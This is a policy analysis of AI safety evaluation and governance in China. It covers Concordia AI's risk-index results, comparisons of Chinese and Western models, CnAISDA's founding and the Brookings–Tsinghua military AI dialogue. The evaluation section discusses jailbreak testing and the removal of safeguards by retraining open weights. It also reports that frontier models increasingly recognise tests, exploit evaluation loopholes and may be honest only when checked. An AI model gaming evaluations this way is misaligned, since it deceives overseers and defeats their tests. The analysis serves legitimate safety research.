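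| SOSBench, biology | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused more than 80%, and 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| SOSBench, chemistry | Refusing harmful chemistry requests | 30% of models refused more than 80%, and 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| StrongReject | Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past safeguards) | 40% of models scored above 80, and 20% scored below 60 |
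| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50 |

In cyber offence, models scored much higher on knowledge than on practical tasks. The best model scored 88 percent on the knowledge test but only 40 percent on CyBench's practical challenges. Scores on the three cyber tests also rose at very different rates, so the size of the rise in the cyber index depended a good deal on each test's weight.

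The biology results are more worrying because strong capability came with weak safeguards. OpenAI's o4-mini was among the models that beat experts at troubleshooting protocols, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two that beat them on cloning. More than a third of models refused fewer than one in five of the harmful biology requests in SOSBench. Chemistry results changed more slowly, with scores on the chemical part of WMDP rising only slightly over the year and refusal rates hardly changing.

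Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, did much better than other models on capability but only about as well on safety. This is a more extreme version of the pattern in the worked example. Most of the models on the Pareto frontier were reasoning models.

The British government's AISI found similar abilities using its own methods. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, like the London signatories, puts models ahead of experts with doctorates at biology tasks such as laboratory troubleshooting, and it reports the same for chemistry. In cyber offence, models could do apprentice-level tasks in 2023, and in 2025 they completed some tasks that typically need ten years' experience. The British tests are harder to dismiss as quizzes, so they make Concordia AI's biology findings more credible. However, they measure capability, so they do not confirm Concordia AI's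 figures on refusals.

### The 2026 results

Concordia AI released its first-quarter 2026 report on 29 May. AI Safety in China summarised it in a headline as risk trends "splitting apart", with safeguards against misuse improving while safety on loss of control stagnated.

The first half of that is a real change from 2025, when Concordia AI found most biological safeguards inadequate and little progress on chemical ones. It also differs from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests, in which safety scores on cyber offence gradually declined in newer models. Developers may have started to take misuse more seriously since then. They also know ways to reduce it, such as training a model to refuse questions about pathogens and adding a filter to catch the ones it misses.

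There is no equally simple fix for a model that misleads people. Training can teach it to answer honestly when asked the kinds of questions its trainers thought of, but that honesty may not carry over to situations where lying would help it finish a task. This probably explains some of the split. A handful of honesty questions may also be too crude a test to detect real improvement.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The newsletter's 12 August article had a much more alarming headline, which said that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a "key threshold".

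A severalfold rise is much larger than anything in the first report, where the biggest increase over a year was 50 percent. The old capability tests left little room for such a rise. The best model already scored 91.7 on the CyberSecEval 2 exploitation test, so a perfect score would have been only 9 percent higher, and on WMDP-Cyber only 14 percent higher. Even on CyBench, the top score could only have risen two and a half times. Either safeguards collapsed, which would contradict the May report on misuse, or Concordia AI was measuring something new, or capability and the measuring scale both changed. The last seems most likely, because models did become much better at cyberattacks in 2026, as the signatories in London had reported in April, and the platform's old tests were nearly saturated and had to be replaced with harder ones.

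An index from 2025 can't safely be compared with one from version 2.0. If Concordia AI replaced a test, an index of 40 would reflect different tasks in each version. If it changed the formula, a model could get a different index for the same answers. The comparison is fair only if someone runs the older models through the new version and replots all the results on one scale. A severalfold rise would then be serious evidence, but without those reruns, most of the rise could come from the change of version.

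Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and test it years later, but outsiders cannot retest a model offered only through its developer's own service once the developer withdraws it. A redrawn line might therefore be more complete for Chinese developers, many of whom publish their weights, than for American ones.

Rankings are more comparable across versions of the tests than index numbers are. If Claude ranks as less risky than Grok on both the old and new tests, a reader can have some confidence in that order even without knowing how far apart they are.

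The Shanghai framework's yellow and red lines depend partly on who might use a model and under what controls, which a score on a public platform hardly reflects. A developer whose model crosses a line on Concordia AI's chart has good reason to investigate, but the crossing alone does not put the model in the framework's yellow or red zone, and it does not oblige the developer to do anything.

### How Chinese and Western models compare

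The first report did not divide neatly between countries. Risk followed different paths in different model families.

| Model family | Developer | Trend in the first report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | OpenAI, United States | Low risk throughout, in all four domains |
| Claude | Anthropic, United States | Low risk throughout, in all four domains |
| Grok | xAI, United States | Sharp rise in loss-of-control risk |
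| DeepSeek | DeepSeek, China | Early spike in cyber, biological and chemical risks, then a decline |
| Qwen | Alibaba, China | Early spike in cyber, biological and chemical risks, then a decline |
| MiniMax | MiniMax, China | Early spike in cyber, biological and chemical risks, then a decline |
| Hunyuan | Tencent, China | Steep rise in biological risk |

Two American developers did best, and only their Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on StrongReject, the jailbreak test. But Grok, also American, had one of the most worrying trends, and three of the four Chinese families were improving on misuse. A government official could not fairly conclude from these results that "Chinese models are unsafe" or that the two countries were level.

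Concordia AI also compared open-weight models with closed ones. The most capable models were mostly closed, but the two groups had similar capability and safety overall. In biology, however, the open-weight models scored noticeably lower. This comparison partly overlaps with the one between countries because many Chinese models are open-weight, but Meta and Mistral have also published weights.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, found a wider gap when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models did better on nearly all the benchmarks, with the biggest differences in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI also found the DeepSeek models far more vulnerable to jailbreaking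 and to hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a model working on someone else's task.

CAISI and Concordia AI agree on jailbreaks, which is valuable because they are based in rival capitals and have different reasons to care about the issue. DeepSeek's weakness against jailbreaks would raise its score on a risk index, while its weaker cybersecurity skills would lower it. In the simplified formula above, a model that scores 50 for capability and refuses only 40 percent of harmful requests has an index of 30. A stronger model that scores 90 and refuses 60 percent has an index of 36, so it looks riskier despite its better safeguards. A claim that one country's models are "riskier" could therefore mean that they are more capable or that their safeguards are weaker.

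Claude also does well in other rankings. In late 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on the centre's risk index, and called it the safest frontier model of the time. The centre helped write two of the tests that Concordia AI uses, so this is not fully independent evidence, but it does suggest that Claude's good results don't depend on one organisation's way of adding up scores.

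*The Chinese AI Surge* (Kerravala, 2025) reported on safety tests in which one Chinese model, apparently from MiniMax, matched or beat Claude and GPT. This need not contradict the platform's results, because MiniMax's risk had been falling and a model can do very well on one set of harmful requests and badly on another.

The two biology refusal tests show how large that effect can be. On SciKnowEval, 40 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of requests, but only 15 percent did so on SOSBench's biology questions. A developer or a critic of the industry could therefore cite whichever test supported their case.

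People also disagree about what a safety test should include. CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, found that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. By that description, Concordia AI's platform is closer to the foreign kind. CAISI measured how often models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. A Chinese content regulator could easily count some of the same answers as compliance. Concordia AI avoids this disagreement by testing for dangers that both governments have reason to fear, which makes its rankings easier to compare between countries.

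CAICT's own tests give details about Chinese models that the platform does not. CAICT rated 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai: one as controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. Against advanced jailbreaks, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. CAICT tested no Western models, so these figures don't show that Chinese models are worse. They do support Concordia AI's view that most developers had inadequate defences against jailbreaks in 2025, and they come from an institute with no obvious reason to make Chinese companies look bad.

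The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies rather than individual models, with experts giving eight developers, including Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, marks from A to F. A company could do well in the index by publishing good policies even if its latest model did poorly on Concordia AI's tests, or the reverse. Concordia AI's scores would be more useful to a buyer choosing a model, though a regulator deciding which company to inspect might learn more from the experts' grades.

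### How far to trust the scores

Because the test questions are public, outsiders can check the platform's tests, but the questions can also end up in a model's training data, by accident or because a developer wants a good score. The model may then do well because it was trained on the answers. This would make it look more dangerous than it is on a capability test, and safer than it is on a refusal test.

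Tests can also be too easy or too artificial. Researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences built PACEbench to address this. It makes models attack several computers at once without telling them which ones are vulnerable, and some tasks include working defences. Seven frontier models solved some of the simple tasks but did much worse on the complex ones, and none got past a real defence such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that the models of 2025 were not yet a significant threat in real attacks. Concordia AI's report from about the same time warned of rapidly growing cyberattack capabilities. Both conclusions were reasonable, since scores on simpler tasks can rise very quickly before a model can manage a complete attack. By the time of the London Declaration in April 2026, the PACEbench conclusion was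 out of date.

Elicitation is a bigger problem. A platform that tests many models with fixed questions cannot spend weeks drawing out each model's full capabilities, as a determined attacker might. The capability scores are therefore minimum estimates, as Tse and colleagues accept for such tests generally. Safeguard scores have a similar flaw, because StrongReject uses 31 jailbreak methods and an attacker needs only one outside that set. Both errors tend to make models look less risky than they are.

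The underestimate is probably largest for open-weight models. In the simplified formula, the model that scored 100 for capability and refused 80 percent of requests had an index of 20. If its weights are public, someone can retrain it to stop refusing, which raises the index to 100. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model with and without its safeguards grows with model size. They also note that retraining on harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards, so a business that adapts a model may make it less safe than the version Concordia AI tested. Concordia AI's finding that open and closed models had similar safety therefore applies to models as developers released them.

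Outside testers usually have to reach closed models such as Claude or GPT through the same public interface as paying customers. If they get a refusal, they can't always tell whether it came from the model or from a separate filter. The difference hardly matters for testing what customers can get, but it matters much more if someone steals the weights, because the thief could run the model without the filter. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted closed model, and Tse and colleagues point out that this can override its safeguards.

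Models that recognise tests cause the most trouble for the loss-of-control scores. According to Tse and colleagues, frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Refusal tests can still be somewhat useful when this happens, because a model that refuses in a test will often refuse elsewhere. Honesty tests are less reliable, because a model that is honest only when it thinks it is being checked will pass, and that is the kind of model they are meant to catch. A flat honesty score in the May 2026 report could mean that honesty had not changed, or that it had got worse while models became better at spotting the test. Telling these apart requires evidence about how the models behave in ordinary use.

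Besides tampering tests, Tse and colleagues want developers to test again whenever they make a material change to a model's training data, its tools or the way they release it. Concordia AI could not do most of this on a public platform that scores dozens of products, though it could in principle tamper with the open-weight models. It would need Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreement to do the same with Claude and GPT, and without it the results for the two groups would no longer be comparable.

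A Beijing organisation that grades American and Chinese companies will also face questions about favouritism. Concordia AI's published results show no obvious sign of it, since they gave the best marks to OpenAI and Anthropic and reported a steep rise in biological risk from Tencent's models. A Chinese critic could instead complain that American tests favour American developers, who may know the tests better and train with them in mind.

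Concordia AI, which calls itself an independent social enterprise, wrote its open-weight framework with Z.ai and was paid by DeepSeek for a separate evaluation. It needs good relations with both companies to keep getting such work. A biased tester could favor a partner without falsifying anything, by choosing a test on which the partner did well or by waiting for the partner's next release before publishing. When test sets are public, outsiders can check the scores of any model that is still available, but they cannot check why the tester chose one test over another.

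## What the exchanges contributed to China's AI safety institute counterpart

In February 2025, eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its founders presented it as China's equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes. Several of them had signed joint statements with Western scientists over the previous two years, so CnAISDA is the best available test of whether unofficial exchange changes institutions.

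*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs CnAISDA's origins from dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese-language media and Communist Party documents. Interviews are useful for learning who pushed for the body, because most of the lobbying took place in private. They are less helpful on why the government agreed, and the three researchers could not establish which department had backed it. Guest had also co-written the guide for organisers of the scientists' dialogues, so he had some professional interest in finding that dialogues work. The researchers nevertheless openly acknowledge how little CnAISDA does.

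### From Bletchley to Paris

In May 2023, Chinese academics and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The scientists' Oxford dialogue followed in October. A month later, the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and invited China despite strong objections. China signed the summit's declaration on catastrophic risks, and Britain and the United States announced the first two safety institutes at the summit. According to Singer and colleagues, those institutes motivated China's AI safety advocates to set up a counterpart.

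The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute surfaced in public in June 2024, at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who leads the Future of Life Institute, spoke on an AI safety panel there, and several Chinese panellists responded to his comments with enthusiasm for such an institute. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, reported rumours "throughout 2024" that leading Chinese figures were lobbying for one. If he was right, the panel probably made public a campaign that had already begun.

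In July 2024, the party leadership called for an AI safety supervision system in the decision of its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for five years. More would-be national institutes then appeared. Shanghai and Beijing each set up a municipal body, and new websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute.

In a September 2024 speech at the United Nations, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives the same words as a translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. The name, and with it the plan for a network, was therefore circulating five months before CnAISDA launched.

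The international network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November. China was not a member, although some Chinese experts joined individual sessions. CnAISDA held its launch event in Paris on 11 February 2025.

### A coalition based at Tsinghua

The British and American governments created new offices for their institutes, while CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research organisations connected to the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. CAICT tests models. The China Center has little history in AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent industrial development as a counterweight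 to the safety specialists.

CnAISDA has an address and telephone number at Tsinghua. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. Its website existed only in English. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

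Competition at home is a simpler explanation for China's choice of a network than imitation of other countries. Several institutions wanted the role, and a coalition spared the government from choosing between them. Canada, France and India also chose networks, but China is unlikely to have copied France or India, which announced theirs in January 2025, four months after Zeng's slide.

### The same people in both stories

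Four people and one institute connect the scientists' dialogues with CnAISDA. All four had worked on AI safety or governance in China before the first dialogue.

| | In unofficial exchanges | In CnAISDA | Earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Co-founded the scientists' dialogues | Spoke at the Paris launch | Raised AI safety in public talks from about 2020 |
| Xue Lan | Signed two of the first three dialogue statements | Chaired the Paris launch | Chaired the committee behind a ministry's AI ethics norms in 2021 |
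| Fu Ying | Signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements | Announced it in Paris and in a newspaper article, but did not appear on its website | Led work on a set of AI principles by 2019 |
| Zeng Yi | Signed the Oxford statement | One of its listed experts | Researched AI ethics and governance, and sits on a national AI governance committee |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025 | Founding member, and co-organiser of the launch | – |

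The dialogues therefore cannot have introduced these people to the subject. The 2021 norms from Xue's committee included a call to keep AI under human control at all times, two years before the Oxford meeting. The involvement of the Qi Zhi Institute, which bears Yao's Chinese given name, in both the dialogues and CnAISDA is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. The institute hosted the scientists five months after CnAISDA's launch, and the overlap may show only that Yao uses the same institute for different projects.

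International contact could still have made the Chinese participants more influential at home. Singer and colleagues argue that the presence of senior Chinese figures at foreign meetings helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject. According to Sheehan, such influence might reach the government through Chinese academics, who fill official advisory bodies and help develop policy, a role that company executives more often play in American debates. A scientist who returned from Oxford with new arguments would have been able to present them to people in government.

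### What the founding document borrowed

In Paris, CnAISDA's founders distributed a proposal for international cooperation, which Singer and colleagues excerpt in both languages. The proposal is some of the best evidence that the dialogues mattered. In its opening paragraph, the founders credit "various consensuses formed within the scientific community", alongside government summits, with showing that countries want to cooperate. In the third proposal, they call for scientific consensus on risks and red lines, and for thresholds that would give early warning of AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe or threatening human survival. The scientists' Beijing statement was about red lines, and early-warning thresholds were central to their Venice statement, which Yao and Fu signed five months before the launch.

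The Chinese text differs on both points. It describes the goal as "further" (进一步) building scientific consensus on red lines, which implies that some consensus already existed. The English version has no such word. But the Chinese text contains no thresholds, only "early warning" (预警), and doesn't specify the level of capability that should trigger a warning. The founders, or their translator, apparently made the English version closer to the dialogues' vocabulary than the Chinese version, which Chinese officials would read.

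Yao and his colleagues used phrases from the dialogues to describe the body, but they might have founded it even without the dialogues.

### Why the government might have agreed

Singer and colleagues see CnAISDA as evidence that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty or a formal international body. They may well be right, but their account covers official summits as well as unofficial meetings. The Bletchley summit was a meeting of governments, and the institutes that advocates in China wanted to match were government offices. Even if foreign ideas led to CnAISDA's founding, the intermediaries could have contributed much less than the British government did.

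Domestic research is another possible cause. CAICT published a framework for AI security in 2018. In 2021 Gao Wen, a Peking University dean who had briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a paper arguing that a self-improving general AI would bring catastrophe unless people took countermeasures. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* counted more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations by the end of that year. This work explains why China had eight institutions ready to join, but not why they needed a joint body for talking to foreigners. It also wasn't wholly separate from foreign ideas. Gao's argument about an "intelligence explosion" was already familiar abroad, though he could have learned of it from published papers without attending any dialogues.

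The party's own priorities changed too. Sheehan notes that the Third Plenum decision placed AI safety near food safety, drug safety and biosecurity, which suggests that the leadership meant large public dangers, not just politically sensitive content. However, an official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms instead of the dangers of frontier models. The plenum also called for supervision, but CnAISDA does not supervise anyone, which is odd if the party created it to carry out that decision.

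At the Paris launch, Xue gave a different official origin for CnAISDA, introducing it as a way to implement China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) from I-AIIG, the Tsinghua governance institute he leads. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American research nonprofit MIRI, dates that initiative to 20 October 2023. The Oxford participants finished their meeting that day and released their statement eleven days later, so the statement cannot have influenced the initiative. But Xue had obvious reasons to cite one of President Xi's policies at an official event, and his remark may reveal more about how he justified the association than where he got the idea.

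The wish for a seat in international talks fits more of the facts. Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about exclusion from global AI governance, according to Sheehan, and other governments then built a network without them. This would explain the launch at a foreign summit, the English-only website and the lack of testing staff. The timing also fits reasonably well. Governments had agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to develop the network, and China had not joined them. The San Francisco meeting came too late to have inspired the plan, because Zeng had shown his slide two months earlier. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

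These explanations are compatible, because the people who propose an institution and those who approve it can have different reasons. Most plausibly, a few well-connected experts who already worried about catastrophic risks saw the British and American institutes and wanted one, and officials agreed because it would give China a representative abroad. The dialogues gave those experts foreign allies, some of their vocabulary and perhaps more standing at home. There is little evidence that China would have lacked a counterpart without the dialogues. Ten jurisdictions had launched institutes by the Paris summit, and the scientists' meetings are unlikely to have caused Kenya's or Japan's.

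### Evidence that would settle the question

The earliest written proposal for a Chinese institute would help most in explaining why it was created. A draft from before November 2023 would rule out imitation of the British and American institutes. A draft from 2024 that cited the Beijing red lines, or named foreign scientists as future partners, would strengthen the case that the dialogues contributed. One that focused mainly on the risk of exclusion from the new network would support the explanation that China wanted to be included in international discussions. Testimony from the officials who approved the institute would be more useful than further interviews with the founders, who naturally remember their own part in events.

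It would also be useful to compare Chinese experts who attended the dialogues with equally worried colleagues who did not. If only the attendees lobbied for an institute, the meetings probably made a difference. If both groups did, their shared concern would be enough to explain the lobbying. Because organisers choose participants partly for their existing interest, a researcher would need to know what each person thought before the first invitation.

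CnAISDA's later behaviour is weaker evidence of why it was created. A body created to reduce catastrophic risks, rather than to represent China, should eventually go beyond conferences and test models or press developers to do so. But the founders may have wanted this and lacked the money or authority to do it.

### CnAISDA's record to late 2026

CnAISDA's first major public activity after the launch was a plenary session on development and safety, which it organised at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI noted that none of the conference's main sessions had previously focused on safety. At the session, Huo Fupeng, a director at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, became the first official to confirm publicly that several institutions had founded CnAISDA with government support.

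CAICT's voluntary company commitments also reappeared at the session in revised form. Signatories now promised to join international dialogues and share good practice on managing risk. The revised text also covered the misuse of AI in high-risk scenarios but did not define "frontier" risks. Accounts of who signed differ. Concordia AI found five new companies listed alongside the original 17, while Singer, Elmgren and Guest, writing in AI Frontiers, described DeepSeek as absent from the second round. The website may have carried over the old signatures.

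CnAISDA was less visible at the next global summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. I-AIIG (2026) described a Chinese presence of ministry officials, diplomats and Tsinghua experts without mentioning the association. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* contrasted this muted showing with the Paris launch and suggested the Chinese New Year holiday might be one reason. The summit's final declaration also omitted frontier AI, which CnAISDA was created to discuss, so the association had less to gain by attending.

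CnAISDA discussed testing methods at a closed meeting in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. More than 70 people attended, including members of British, American, Dutch, Singaporean, South Korean and Indian delegations. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Xu Wei of Tsinghua spoke about benchmarking, and a Shanghai AI Laboratory researcher described a model for grading an organisation's safety capability. According to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), participants also discussed how countries might recognise each other's standards, and Yao argued that "reproducible evaluations" build trust. The public account includes no test questions or results, so it is unclear whether participants could reproduce any of the evaluations afterwards.

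No public evidence shows that CnAISDA has tested a model itself. Its members do the testing under their own names. For example, Ding reported that CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led benchmark that would address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* lists CnAISDA, ministries, the security services and the military among the many Chinese bodies with a stake in frontier AI, but concludes that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI's risks.

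Chinese developers publish few safety test results. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the firm found published safety results for only 31 models, nine of which had results available by the launch date. Companies may have run other tests privately. Most of the period also came before CnAISDA existed, so the total cannot show whether the association has made a difference, though a breakdown by year might.

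CnAISDA has not replaced the intermediaries either. It gives foreign institutes an obvious Chinese contact, but one of its members, the Beijing Academy of AI, has been on the US Entity List since March 2025. The listing restricts trade and technology transfer rather than conversation, though AI Frontiers expected it to discourage contact as well. Yao continued to convene the scientists' dialogues, and Xue spoke at Concordia AI's forum in July 2026. I-AIIG (2026) reported that CnAISDA experts and a CAICT engineer attended a meeting at Tsinghua on 6 March 2026, where visiting researchers from the Safe AI Forum presented work on how countries could verify compliance with an agreement on extreme AI risks.

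## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and official US–China talks

The scientists who signed the consensus statements reached officials through their reputations. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) rely more on former officials. Since October 2019, the two institutions have run a private dialogue on AI and national security, mostly about weapons and war. The two governments have since begun discussing AI directly, sometimes on the same subjects, and participants in the dialogue have claimed some credit.

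### Former officials in neutral countries

Colin Kahl, who has led the American delegation, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Ryan Hass directs Brookings' China centre and helped run Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in 2015. R. David Edelman, another former US official, has taken part for seven years. On the Chinese side, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, chaired CISS when the dialogue began. She also signed three of the scientists' statements.

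Several participants explained the dialogue's origins at a public panel in January 2025, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, then at Brookings, had worried about an arms race in which each country built up military AI because the other was doing so, with no channel for explaining what either intended. He also thought it made sense to begin with two countries because norms on nuclear weapons had started between two powers and spread from there. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, recalled that Brookings approached the Chinese side at a forum in July 2019, and the first meeting followed three months later.

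The teams had met nine times by February 2024 and 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). That is about two rounds a year. They met in third countries, or by video during the pandemic, and each side kept largely the same members. The Berggruen Institute, which also co-hosted the scientists' meeting in Venice, and the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest's Minderoo Foundation have funded the work.

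Hass and Kahl gave the fullest early account in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in April 2024. They wrote that both teams had deliberately kept quiet, partly so that their governments could gain the confidence to talk to each other. By then the teams had agreed on three principles:

- AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause disproportionate harm.
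- Such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control.
- Humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

Xiao thought the dialogue had met its original aims of mutual understanding and trust among the experts, but she acknowledged that tension between the two countries had made progress difficult and somewhat limited. Hass described the progress as "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then a sudden advance.

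### Two glossaries

The participants found early on that they could not be sure what the other side meant by basic terms. In Munich in February 2024, according to Brookings, they compared their first six terms, including lethality, autonomous weapons and the ways people and machines interact. Each team set out definitions that its own government's agencies had published, which showed the other side how officials used the words. The teams did not try to write joint definitions.

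The results came out in August 2024 as two parallel glossaries, one by the American experts and one by the Chinese, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Public accounts often describe them as a single glossary. Forrest called the result a "common glossary", and the state-run China Daily reported Kahl describing a shared one. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) noted more precisely that the two sides had still not finalised a glossary they both agreed on.

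The differences can change what an agreement covers. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) defines weapons to include devices that defend against attack. Under that definition, a limit on AI in "weapons" would also cover an interceptor that only shoots down incoming missiles. Modern Diplomacy found that the Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control", a phrase missing from the American terms. The agreed principle of "oversight or control" avoids this problem without solving it, because it could describe either an operator who approves every strike or one who watches a screen and can interrupt.

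The teams moved on to defining AI risk terms at their twelfth round, in February 2025. They proposed 20 terms, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Another instalment of the glossary followed in January 2026. Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined through the terminology group, said that people who agreed on the need to manage risks repeatedly faced the question of what the risks were. Some of the risks seemed to her to be familiar cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse.

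### How an AI accident becomes a crisis

Melanie Sisson of the American delegation proposed a model of how a military crisis involving AI might unfold, in four phases: initiation, action, effect and response (Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*). Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao of CISS responded in the same publication.

Suppose the software on a naval drone mistakes a coastguard ship for a missile boat, and the drone fires and kills sailors. The mistake is the initiation, the firing is the action, and the deaths are the effect. The other country's response might be to rescue the survivors, attack the drone's base, or retaliate elsewhere. If it retaliates with its own AI-enabled weapons, those can fail too and start the cycle again. The attacked country sees only the action and its effects, so it has to guess whether the drone malfunctioned or was ordered to fire.

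Sisson lists three kinds of technical failure that could start a crisis: a model error that engineers can identify, a model error that they can't, and natural interference that distorts a signal. She also lists four kinds of government use, based on whether a military disrupts or destroys something and whether the act is deliberate rather than accidental or unauthorised.

The two countries would then have to decide which dangers to deal with first. The usual method is to multiply the probability of an event by its seriousness, but Sisson points out that there is no accepted way to estimate these probabilities. One alternative she gives is to count the foreseeable scenarios for each type of system, though this misses the scenarios nobody foresees. Another is to start with the systems closest to deployment, which requires predicting how fast the technology will develop. Sun prefers to start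 with mature systems while monitoring newer ones in case they suddenly come into use.

Kahl raised the harder problem of verification. Arms control works poorly when inspectors cannot tell military from civilian uses, and with AI they often could not tell which military drones or satellites had AI software. Inspections close enough to find out might expose weaknesses or amount to espionage. He therefore suggested steps worth taking without verification, such as a shared classification of failures and incidents, notice of exercises with autonomous systems, and standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled platform has unintended effects. He also wanted the two militaries to exchange their principles for testing such systems, and to document their processes but not their code.

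Sun added that crisis channels should include technical means of telling a fault from a deliberate attack. The military experts who met in Thailand had also had trouble telling the two apart. Sun also warned that a human who formally approves a machine's decisions may have little real chance to intervene.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed an official AI dialogue in November 2023. In April 2024, a few weeks before it began, Hass and Kahl published a proposed agenda that covered human oversight of military AI; AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, dams and power grids; AI assistance with dangerous pathogens; and deepfakes that interfere in politics.

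The envoys met in Geneva in May 2024. Sun writes that they discussed technological risks, global governance and issues of mutual concern, a description too general to show whether they used any of this advice. In July 2026 Hass said on a Brookings podcast that the meeting had been "shambolic". In his view, the Biden administration had not done the diplomatic groundwork, and the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. This happened despite nearly five years of private meetings intended partly to prepare for official ones.

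The dialogue more plausibly influenced the statement that followed. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had publicly reported the same principle seven months earlier. Forrest said that this progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". Kahl said, more cautiously, that the principle had emerged as an area of agreement in the dialogue and that the participants were proud the two presidents had endorsed it. Concordia AI's newsletter credited the official talks in Geneva instead.

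The US government needed little persuading. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already required human involvement in all critical decisions about using nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year, according to The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024). Kahl was a senior Pentagon official in that administration, so he may have brought the American position into the dialogue, rather than the dialogue shaping the American position.

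What changed in Beijing is less clear. The Diplomat argued in July 2024 that China had little reason to want such a deal, because it would look as though Washington had coaxed Beijing into a promise the Americans had already made, but Xi agreed to one four months later. The evidence shows only that the dialogue anticipated the statement. Private discussion may have helped Chinese experts find wording their government could accept, but none of these accounts quotes a serving official who says so.

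The promise also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so software could still shape what a president sees before making that decision. Sun thinks that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic and that the two countries need to identify red lines within those systems. Kahl has proposed a further pledge that neither side will use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems.

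### The 2026 talks

After a two-year pause, Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to set up a new dialogue. The Chinese announcement gave no details of its scope. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. He said talks might begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about 18 weeks to begin.

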